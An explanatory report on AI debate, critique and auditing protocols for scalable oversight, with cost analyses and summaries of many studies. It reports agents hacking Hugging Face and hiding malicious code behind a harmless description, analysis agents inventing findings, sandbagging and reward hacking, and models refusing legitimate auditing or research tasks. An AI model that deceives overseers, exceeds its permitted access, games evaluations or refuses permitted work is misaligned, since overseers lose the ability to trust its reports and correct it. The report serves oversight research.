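The best verifiers' recall also rose, from around 30% in about March 2025 to about 83% by February 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to reach 99%.

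A 90-fold fall in token prices would reduce the break-even value in the worked example from $4 to about four cents. If all prices fell by the same factor, one debate would still cost as much as 41 weak verdicts, but the difference in dollars would be much smaller. Better models also leave less room for a protocol to improve results. When one verifier already finds 99% of errors, even a perfect protocol can raise recall by only one percentage point.

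The 99% figure applies to papers with a single error, and recall falls when a paper contains several. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured false alarms only with an earlier model, so the false-alarm rate that accompanies the record recall is unknown. They also found that the verifiers' confidence was too unreliable to show which papers could skip human review. People would still have to read the papers, and the cost of their time has not fallen 90-fold.

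### When the judge is a person

If a person is the judge, reading time costs far more than tokens. In the worked example, the question and the debate come to about 1,700 words. Someone who reads 230 words a minute and earns $40 an hour needs seven and a half minutes to read them, which costs $5. The tokens for the debaters' speeches cost eight cents. Reading only the question would cost about $1.09, so debate adds about $4 per question. A two-point gain in accuracy is worth that only if a correct verdict is worth at least about $200.

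This calculation includes no time for thinking. Reviewers in McAleese et al. typically spent fifty minutes on a piece of code, which would cost $33 at the same wage.

Counting human time also makes debate look better compared with voting. One debate costs as much as 41 verdicts from the weak AI judge, but less than five verdicts from people. Matching the methods on tokens would make debate look expensive even though the tokens cost almost nothing.

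When the judge is human, it can therefore make sense to use far more computation to reduce how much the judge has to read. Each minute saved is worth 67 cents, which would pay for eight more sets of speeches. A developer could run ten debates and show the judge only the clearest one, or have the debaters argue at length and show only the point on which they still disagree. An elaborate protocol could then cost less than its competitor even if it used a hundred times as many tokens, but the judge would have to trust whatever chose the material.

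### METR's $400,000 investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case in which there was far too much for people to read. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

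The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimated that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. At $40 an hour, $400,000 would pay one person to work full-time for about five years, or 10,000 hours. METR thought a similar investigation would be completely infeasible in the same time without AI.

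The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages that were often hard to understand, and the investigators struggled to check even a sample. At three minutes a page, reading them all once would take more than fifty hours. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

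Asking another agent to check did not always help. One agent in the hack had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make the deception clear. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have made the episode sound too serious, partly because other agents had approved the submission. The investigators also could not rule out that the analysis agents were misleading them, since some of the hacking agents had run on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

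### False alarms and the people who check them

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled for misbehaviour. At a false-positive rate of 5% (one innocent transcript flagged in twenty), the strongest auditors caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging came from models instructed to sabotage their tasks, so spontaneous cases might be easier or harder to spot.

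Trying to catch more misbehaviour produced more false alarms. Hall and Thompson concluded that the auditors they tested were very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but unsuitable when it is important to catch nearly every case. Two stronger models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, could not be used as auditors because they refused to do the task with the study's prompt.

A false-positive rate of 5% can create a lot of work when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 transcripts out of 100,000 contain sandbagging. An auditor that catches 80% of them flags 80 real cases and about 5,000 innocent transcripts. If a person paid $40 an hour spends ten minutes on each flagged transcript, the checking takes about 850 hours and costs about $34,000, or more than $400 for each real case.

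A complex protocol could easily pay for itself in this situation. Suppose a debate about each flagged transcript cost a dollar, many times the price in the worked example. The debates would still save money if they cleared more than 15% of the transcripts without also clearing the ones that contain real misbehavior.

Checking flagged transcripts by hand can still be worth the effort. In a 2026 experiment by Anthropic, an automated auditing agent found only one of three saboteur models. A human auditor found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that automated scoring had rated highest for concerning behaviour.

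Another way to save human time is to let the AI decide only the cases where it is reliable. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Ni, 2026) measures how many transcripts an AI judge can decide alone while keeping its error rate on them below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, a small judge trained for the task could take over 30% to 59% of the work. The frontier models in the comparison cost more, but none of them met the standard on both main datasets.

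The guarantee can fail when many agents attempt the same tasks, because a judge that misunderstands one task may misjudge every attempt at it. Ni found that a method that ignored these shared mistakes could appear to automate 98% of the work, yet exceed its error limit in 17.5% of repeated samples of the tasks. Under the method that accounted for them, people would still have to read between 410 and 700 of every 1,000 transcripts, and up to a tenth of the AI's verdicts on the rest could be wrong.

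## Debate when the judge cannot see the evidence

The best-known successes of debate come from experiments in which the debaters have read a story and the judge has not. This is a form of sandwiching in which the judge stands in for the non-expert and someone who has read the story stands in for the expert. Michael explained in a 2024 talk that researchers use it because repeatable sandwiching tests are otherwise hard to devise.

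### The QuALITY design

The stories come from QuALITY, a reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected its 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, which are mostly old science-fiction stories and average about 5,000 tokens. To find the hard questions, they gave five people 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer. A question counted as hard if most of these people got it wrong while readers with unlimited time agreed on the right answer. About half the questions were hard by this definition, and a majority vote of three new readers was right on 89% of them.

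In its standard form, a debate about one of these questions runs as follows:

1. The researchers keep two of the four answers: the correct one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting.
2. Two debaters read the story, and each gets one answer to defend.
3. The debaters write arguments supported by short quotations. Software compares the quotations with the story and marks exact matches as verified.
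4. The judge reads the question, the arguments and the quotations, but never the story, and picks an answer.

Obscure fiction, such as a forgotten story from the 1950s, has an advantage as test material because few people know anything about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points out that researchers need to know what judges believed before a debate, because otherwise they may credit the debate with knowledge the judges already had.

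### Two null results

In the first experiments, judges could see the story only briefly. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers, with up to three quotations each. The writers earned five times as much for each judge they persuaded of a wrong answer as for each they persuaded of a right one. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story and any help that came with it.

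On the largest group of questions, about half the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time when they got only the story, 73.3% when they also got the quotations, and 71.7% when they got both the quotations and the arguments. Judges who got the quotations without the arguments were also the most accurate on the remaining questions. The median judge finished in 54 seconds with quotations and 69 seconds without them. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

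The writers had not answered each other's arguments, so rebuttals might have helped the judges. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of them. The researchers chose the best 16 of 32 judges and allowed up to five minutes for each judgment. Accuracy was 74.8% when judges saw only the story and the quotations, 72.8% when they also saw the arguments, and 72.2% when they saw the rebuttals too. The arguments still made no significant difference after the researchers increased the reward judges got for abstaining when unsure.

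These two experiments are a severe test of debate because both sides of the comparison had the same quotations, so any improvement would have had to come from the arguments. There was no improvement in either experiment.

### Skilled debaters and a blind judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and a team mostly at New York University hid the story from the judge completely. They recruited 19 people to debate and judge, including 12 from the university's debate team. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. The judge could question them and decided when to end the debate. In assigned consultancy, the single expert had twice the space.

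| Who argued | Debate, judge correct | Assigned consultancy, judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

The ten-point advantage with human debaters was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the difference with GPT-4 was not. As a consultant, GPT-4 rarely misled judges. They were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer misled the judge in 40% of sessions.

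In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The researchers did not test judges without any help, but these starting probabilities were close to chance, so debate between people raised accuracy from roughly chance to 84%. The team estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong official answer.

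Michael's team suggested several reasons why they succeeded where Parrish and colleagues had not. Their judges could ask questions and let the debate continue until they were satisfied, and could not skim the story instead of reading the arguments. The baselines also differed. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments and quotations with the same quotations alone, while Michael's team compared debate with a consultant who was often lying.

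Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus a penalty of 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who immediately rated the answers equally likely would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three settings. Although they were right at least 74% of the time in those settings, confident mistakes and extra rounds lowered their scores more than listening raised them.

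### Models as debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got language models to argue well enough for debate to beat consultancy. In their main comparison, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a model that had not seen the story selected the most persuasive one, so a three-round debate between two debaters required 96 candidate speeches. Both protocols limited the final transcript to 900 words so that neither had the advantage of giving the judge more to read.

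GPT-4 Turbo was also the AI judge. Separately, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

| What the judge had | AI judge, % correct | Human judges, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48 | 60 |
| Assigned consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| The story itself | 92.5 | 89 |

Debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between the AI judge with no help and the same judge when it could read the story. Consultancy barely improved on guessing, because the judge was the overly trusting AI that Michael described.

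Debate seems to have closed almost the whole gap for the human judges, but this comparison is less exact. The 60% comes from a separate experiment with 24 other questions, and the 89% is Pang and colleagues' figure for a vote of three readers. Khan and colleagues expected people who read the story to do better than 89% on their questions, because they had selected clearer ones.

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants had the opposite effect. This is some of the best evidence for debate as a training method, since a developer who doesn't know the right answers could still reward debaters for winning.

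The AI judges did best after one or two rounds of debate, and the researchers used three mainly so that each criticism could get a reply. Collecting more verdicts on the same debate helped more than adding rounds. Taking the majority of three verdicts from the AI judge raised its accuracy by four percentage points. Pooling the verdicts of up to six human judges, weighted by confidence, raised human accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. A developer with money left after a short debate should probably spend it on more judges.

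Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, repeated the experiment on a small budget, using the original code and GPT-4 Turbo in every role. Fleming skipped the selection among 16 speeches and ran 40 trials per condition, for about $60 in total. The judge was right 40% of the time alone, 82.5% after a debate and 85% with the story. When the judge could question the debaters, accuracy was 75%. A consultant defending the right answer produced 39 correct verdicts out of 40, and one defending the wrong answer produced 13, for an average of 65%. (Fleming's table gives 57.5%, which is an arithmetic slip.)

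With 40 trials, the margin of error on the debate result is about 12 points either way, so the replication cannot show whether debate nearly matched giving the judge the full story. It does suggest that debate does not need 96 candidate speeches to beat the judge alone.

### Finding evidence or judging arguments?

Debate could help a judge who cannot see the evidence by supplying the right passages or by helping the judge reason about them. Several results suggest that the passages matter more. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, the AI judge was much more accurate when debaters submitted only quotations than when they submitted quotations and arguments together, and it was least accurate with arguments alone. The researchers kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read, but 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations. Poor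 quotations from the debater with the right answer were the most common cause of human judges' errors, present in 67% of cases.

This agrees with Parrish and colleagues' finding that quotations helped hurried readers but arguments did not. Elasky and colleagues likewise conclude that some of debate's gains on QuALITY come from finding evidence rather than better checking, since the advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage.

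If so, a search tool that shows the judge relevant passages might do the same job with fewer resources. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a similar idea on people checking facts in AI outputs. People relied too much on an assistant that displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict, and their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence. A neutral search tool would have been a stronger baseline on QuALITY than assigned consultancy.

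However, a judge who relies on one person to find the evidence needs that person to be honest. Human consultants in the 2023 experiment revealed more of the story than debaters did, 5.8% compared with 3.5%, yet their judges were less accurate. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts on human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, if one debater leaves out a passage that hurts their case, the opponent wants to quote it. Debate is still a way of finding evidence, but it does not depend on the judge trusting whoever does the searching.

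Training may strengthen this effect. Arnesen and colleagues had their trained debaters and consultants make a single speech for each answer, so the judge saw the same format in both cases. The judge was still more accurate with the debaters, apparently because expecting an opponent had changed what they chose to present.

Quotations also can't prove that something is absent from a text. In an example from Parrish and colleagues, an alien spaceship has captured some people, and the judge has to decide whether it intends to deliver them to its masters or to bounty hunters. Both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship worries about displeasing its masters. The decisive fact is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A blind judge can't verify that from quotations, but can notice that the debater arguing for bounty hunters has quoted no line about them. The debate therefore gives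 the judge evidence of the absence that a list of passages could not, provided that this debater has searched the story thoroughly.

### Handing over the text

When the judge can read the source, the obvious alternative to debate is to let them read it. In Khan and colleagues' experiment with short stories, AI judges were 92.5% accurate when they read the story and 76% accurate when they relied on debate. Debate also costs much more, as the earlier worked example showed, because the debaters have to reread the story before every speech.

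For human judges, whether debate saves money depends on how many questions they have. The stories Khan and colleagues used had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, or 5,250 words. At the reading speed and wage assumed earlier, reading a story of that length takes 23 minutes and costs $15, while reading a 900-word debate takes four minutes and costs $2.60. If debate brings judges within a point or two of people who read the full story, it saves most of the cost of answering one question.

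But a reader who knows the story can answer other questions about it. The people who checked the questions for Pang and colleagues read a whole text and answered 20 questions about it, with three follow-ups on each, in 50 to 60 minutes. Just reading 20 debates would take 78 minutes. Debate therefore makes most sense when there are only a few questions about a long text and nobody will need the text again.

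Debate also makes sense when the source is far too long for anyone to read, as the agents' transcripts were for METR's investigators. Michael's team found it promising that debaters needed to reveal only about 1,000 characters of a typical story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether this would work with a much larger body of evidence. The honest debater would first have to find the decisive passage, and a claim that something appears nowhere would be much harder to check.

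A text can also be too technical for the judge. Giving the judge the whole text would then help little, and quoting from it might not help much either. Someone who cannot follow a proof may not understand three lines of it, even if software has verified that those lines appear in the proof.

### When the judge can check a few facts

A judge who cannot see all the evidence might still be able to check a few claims. A researcher tested this in 2026 with 106 questions about three fictional worlds, each described in about a page. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, debated each question three times. The judge was either the same model or a much smaller one with eight billion parameters.

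The judge could not read the descriptions but could ask another copy of the larger model whether the text supported a particular claim. That model was supposed to answer yes, no or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
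| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse with one or two checks than with none, and five checks were still worse than none. Only the larger judge with 20 checks made no mistakes, in a test of only 39 debates.

The researcher read the debates in which checking turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the honest debater made a true or nearly true claim and the checker called it false. For example, one text said that a penalty had been paid but didn't mention whether anyone disputed it. The checker answered no when asked whether the penalty had been paid without dispute. In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then trusted that debater on the main question.

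A more reliable checker should fix much of the first problem. The second looks more serious for human oversight, because people also tend to trust someone whose minor claims check out. Khan and colleagues' software partly avoided both problems by automatically checking every quotation for an exact match, which leaves little room for error. However, it could not determine whether a quotation was relevant.

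Oddly, the larger judge was right 98% of the time without access to the facts. The correct answers may have been recognisable from their style. In the published example, the correct answer contains specific dates and percentages and the wrong one contains none. The researcher did not test a judge that saw only the question and the two answers, which would have shown how much style mattered. The damage from checking is still real, since all the judges saw the same debates, but the 98% figure is not good evidence that debate can replace access to the facts.

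### From missing information to weaker reasoning

In Khan and colleagues' main comparison, the AI judge was the same model as the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it could not read the story. The result is therefore good evidence that a judge can often find the truth by reading evidence selected by two opposing debaters who know more. That would be useful for supervising an AI that has read far more than any person could.

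The QuALITY debates offer only a hint about a different problem, in which the AI reasons better than its judge. When the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the debates, its accuracy fell significantly after two rounds, while GPT-4 Turbo's did not. The additional argument seems to have confused the weaker judge.

The design also makes lying unusually difficult. Debaters have to work with a fixed text, and the judge knows which quotations are genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct. An advanced AI may know much that it cannot support with a quotation, such as a pattern learned from thousands of examples. The models in these experiments had also been trained to be honest, and the human debaters may not have found the most effective ways to deceive a judge.

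Before Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to tasks with no hidden text, Khan and colleagues had tried debate on such tasks with little success. On nine of ten standard benchmarks, GPT-4 was less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered directly. They then used GPT-4 debaters with a weaker judge, Claude 2, and again found no improvement on tasks such as the MMLU exam questions. They thought this was because Claude 2 could not weigh the arguments well enough. They recommended QuALITY to other researchers partly because hiding the story forces the judge to rely on the debaters.

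## Debate when the judge can see everything

When the judge can see all the material, debaters can help only with reasoning, for example by finding a mistake or suggesting something to check. This makes the judge alone a much harder baseline to beat than it was for the QuALITY stories.

### Nine tasks and five million calls

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of questions, sampling 128 from each of nine sets and making about five million calls to models. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. The five sets without an article covered exam questions from MMLU, school mathematics, graduate-level science, questions that invite common misconceptions, and logic puzzles. The ninth set had college-level questions about images that both the debaters and the judge could see.

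Each question had one right answer and one wrong one. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study. They gave simultaneous speeches over three rounds, and each debater wrote four drafts of every speech and picked the most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open-weight model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Debate beat assigned consultancy throughout. How it compared with the judge answering alone depended on whether there was an article hidden from the judge. When there was, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. On the five text-only sets with no article, debate made Gemma 7B less accurate, probably because that model was too weak to follow the arguments. It also made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate, but this judge was as capable as the debaters, so it had little to gain from their arguments.

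The other two judges are the best test of supervision by a weaker model. GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037), while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). With this many comparisons, a p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence that debate helped. Debate made no significant difference on the image questions.

Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about as accurate after one round of debate as after three, and about as accurate when debaters submitted their only draft as when they chose from four. They varied these settings separately, but if the two results combine, a debate of two speeches, each drafted once, would have done about as well as one of six speeches chosen from 24 drafts. They considered both results mildly bad news for debate as a training method, because picking the most persuasive draft is a rough substitute for training a model to persuade.

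They also read 24 debates, on logic puzzles and common misconceptions, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the judge, reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models get very little practice at judging debates compared with answering questions, so training the judge might help.

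### When the AI chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues also studied what happens when an AI defends the answer it believes, by selecting the existing runs in which the AI happened to be defending the answer it had given when asked directly. That answer was right 88% of the time on questions with an article, 84% on text-only questions without one, and 71% on questions with images.

When the AI's choice was wrong, judges were much more likely to notice in open debate, where a second AI argued against the choice, than in open consultancy. But the second AI's arguments also made judges somewhat less accurate when the choice was right.

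The AI was right 84% of the time, so this trade can easily lower overall accuracy. Judges have to gain more than five percentage points on the AI's wrong answers to make up for each point they lose on its right ones. Open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than debate on questions with a hidden article. On the other questions, the two protocols were about equal for the strongest judge, and consultancy was ahead for the weaker ones.

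Someone who only wants the most accurate verdicts from a mostly reliable AI would therefore have done at least as well with open consultancy as with debate. A developer using the verdicts as rewards has more reason to prefer debate, because each wrong answer the judge accepts trains the AI to repeat the mistake.

### People as judges

Asking people who cannot program to decide what a program does comes close to the situation that worries oversight researchers. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (Rein, 2024) describes two pilots with five such people. They saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to pick the real output after questioning either two debaters or one assigned consultant. They could also search the web.

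Judges were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies. A difference of three verdicts is too small to favour consultancy, and two of the four mistakes in debates were about the same question. Rein does not count the result against debate, because the consultants lied too poorly for the experiment to test what it was meant to. For example, one function counted how many sentences in a text began with the word "I". A consultant who had to claim that "Hello world" contained one such sentence resorted to talk of metaphor and abstract logic, which made the lie obvious. In the second pilot, Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone.

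The pilots did not test judges working alone, and at least one judge reported solving a problem step by step without relying on the AIs. Rein concluded that such experiments need models that can mislead people persistently and well. The same limitation applies to Kenton and colleagues' debaters, which had been trained to be honest.

Recchia and colleagues found a trade-off with people much like the one Kenton and colleagues found with AI judges. Half of their participants read arguments for both answers before chatting with the model. The arguments made people less deferential, which helped when the model was wrong.

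On average, someone who began undecided would have ended up about 83% confident in the model's answer after only chatting, and about 74% confident after also reading the arguments. But the model was usually right, and overall accuracy was not significantly higher with the arguments (73%) than without them (69%).

The most favourable of these studies is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, in which judges with mainstream views became more accurate after the debate. Fewer judges abandoned a correct belief after debate than after consultancy, and the debaters relied mostly on evidence. All the judges were English speakers in the United States, and the subject was COVID-19, on which most people already had opinions. The study is better evidence that debate can correct judges' biases than that it can make up for their lack of ability.

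### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues returned to AI judges in 2026, with much stronger models and a different kind of debate. One copy of a model, the proposer, answers a question. Another copy, the critic, then says whether it agrees and why. After two rounds of simultaneous speeches, a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. They compare this with open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic.

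The questions were 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test in which a model works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer if it exactly matched the target grid.

Elasky and colleagues score the judges by macro-F1. For each class of answer, correct and incorrect, the F1 score is

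F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For incorrect answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and recall is the share of incorrect answers that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

Macro-F1 makes gains on the rarer class look larger than accuracy does. Suppose 75 of 100 programs are correct, and the judge accepts 72 of those and 15 of the 25 faulty ones. Its accuracy is 82% and its macro-F1 is 0.71. If a critic's help means the judge accepts only seven faulty programs, accuracy rises by eight points to 90%, but macro-F1 rises by 15 points to 0.86.

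| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate's gain in macro-F1 over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 points |
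| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate. Measured by accuracy, the three successful pairs improved by 7 to 11 points under the original prompts. Most of this improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers while still accepting nearly all the right ones. This trade-off was better than in Kenton and colleagues' open debates, perhaps because this critic could agree when the answer was right.

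### Why two judges did not benefit

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling whether an answer is correct, and if the judge checks what the critic says instead of summarising it.

Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was clearly better than a judge that sees only the question and the answer, and did not help in the two where they were about equal. A more familiar condition, that models are better at checking answers than at producing them, is not enough for debate to work, because all five critics met it, including the two that did not help.

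To study the second condition, Claude Opus read samples of the judges' responses and recorded whether the judge had done any checking of its own. The three judges that benefited had done some checking in at least 78% of their correct verdicts under every protocol. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 67% to 82% without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, also checked less when it had a critic. No person verified Claude's ratings, though errors in them would have to be large to explain differences of this size.

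In one failure, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, accepted a faulty program with 99% confidence without properly checking it. The program should have printed 1 for an input of zero, but it printed 4. The critic correctly named zero as the failing input, though it misreported the output. The judge then drew up a table of tests in which the program had a special rule for zero, but the code contained no such rule.

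Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in two, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough without the other. The three successful pairs were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues present the conditions as a hypothesis and suggest testing the critic and judge on a small set of questions with known answers before running debate. This is sensible, but such questions are hardest to find for the work that most needs oversight.

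A faulty answer key can also make debate look worse than it is. In earlier experiments by the same team on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, after a debate judges accepted 90% of the programs that failed the tests, against 30% when they saw only the proposer's answer. The team traced much of this to errors in the benchmark. One task asked for a value for each day in a range, including both ends. For 1 to 10 January that means ten values, but the tests required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the tests. An automated review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, so the 90% figure is poor evidence against debate.

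### One critique instead of a debate

Elasky and colleagues also stopped some debates after the critic's opening statement, so the judge saw only the answer and one critique. The table below gives the percentage of wrong verdicts in each case. Its first column is the sum of the critic's own two kinds of error.

| Judge | Critic's own verdict | Judge sees answer only | Judge after open consultancy | Judge after one critique | Judge after full debate |
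|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 10.7 | 21.7 | 19.5 | 11.3 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2 | 24.2 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.8 | 37.0 | 30.3 | 20.0 | 19.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20.3 | 16.7 | 18.1 | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.7 | 25.1 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 22.4 |

The three judges that benefited got essentially all of the benefit from one critique. Their verdicts after one critique matched their verdicts after a full debate on 94% to 99% of questions.

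A full debate and a verdict cost two to four times as much as a critique and a verdict. Excluding the original answer, a critique and a verdict cost 2.1 cents per question for the larger Qwen pair, 13 cents for the Gemini pair and 76 cents for the Claude pair. With a full debate, the costs were 5.9 cents, 49 cents and $1.55. For Qwen, verdicts were slightly worse after the extra rounds. On the logic puzzles, the extra rounds produced a net gain of one correct verdict in about 120 for Gemini and the same for Claude. Taken at face value, that is about $43 per additional correct verdict with Gemini and $94 with Claude, but a difference of one question could easily be chance.

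Elasky and colleagues limit this conclusion to verdicts on finished answers. Rebuttals could still help in training, either because debaters would learn to use them better or because expecting a reply would change what they say first.

### Did debate win by using more computation?

Consultancy has one speaker and debate has two, so debate's advantage might come from the extra computation. Elasky and colleagues tried to rule this out by adding a second consultant for the two Qwen pairs. They write that this "does not close the gap to debate" and report differences of +0.021 (p = 0.24) and −0.056 (p = 0.003).

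A reader would naturally take these for differences between debate and double consultancy. They are not. The appendix shows that each figure is the macro-F1 of double consultancy minus that of *single* consultancy:

| Pair | One consultant | Two consultants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 0.695 | 0.717 | +0.021 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 0.694 | 0.638 | −0.056 |

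The claim still looks right for the larger pair, where debate scored 0.833, about 0.12 above double consultancy. The uncertainty in either figure is too small to explain that gap. The p-value of 0.24 is for adding a second consultant, which made no detectable difference, and not for debate's lead over double consultancy.

For the smaller pair, debate had done no better than a single consultant, so there was no gap to close. The significant result, −0.056, shows that a second consultant made this judge worse, but it doesn't explain why debate helped other judges. The control therefore supports one of the three gains. The two gains on logic puzzles had no such control, which Elasky and colleagues leave to future work.

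The control was also narrow. The second consultant wrote and defended its own answer, and the judge assessed each answer separately. None of the extra compute went into checking the first answer again, which is what the critic does. The same model could have done this by giving several verdicts and taking a vote, or by reasoning for longer about one.

The cost figures are better evidence than the control that higher spending doesn't explain the advantage of a single critique. In all three successful pairs, a single critique cost less than open consultancy and led to far fewer errors. With Gemini, for example, the critique cost 13 cents, compared with 22 for open consultancy, and led to half as many wrong verdicts.

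At equal cost, a majority vote among the judge's own verdicts could compete seriously with a full debate but hardly with a single critique, because a vote needs at least three verdicts. For the price of one critique and a verdict, the judge could have given between one and two verdicts of its own on the Qwen and Claude questions, and slightly more than two on the Gemini ones. For the price of a full debate, it could have given three or four on the Qwen and Claude questions and eight on the Gemini ones.

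### A better prompt or a better judge

Rewording the judge's instructions helped the larger Qwen pair more than adding a second consultant did, at no extra cost. The original prompt instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test of the program. Without these instructions, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 under consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 under debate, so about half of debate's original lead came from the instructions. They had led the judge to reject correct programs, sometimes for bugs that did not exist.

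The simpler prompt made gpt-oss-20B less accurate as a judge, partly because the model began returning verdicts in a format the software could not read. A fair comparison would tune the prompt for each judge and each protocol.

Elasky and colleagues also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that wrote the answers and critiques. With the original prompt, the stronger judge scored 0.801 when it saw only the answer, up from 0.661 for the weaker one. That gain was about four-fifths of what the weaker judge gained from a full debate. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, and with the simpler prompt it was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

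Giving the judge a single critique still improved results by about five points over the answer alone, even though the judge and the critic were now the same model. This suggests the model was better at finding faults with the critic's instructions than with the judge's.

### The critic's own verdict

The critic has already said whether it thinks the answer is correct, so accepting a good critic's verdict without using a judge takes the least compute. Elasky and colleagues report that the three judges that benefited scored within about three points of the critic's macro-F1. They describe this as the judges importing the critic's signal, which also means that the judges added little to it.

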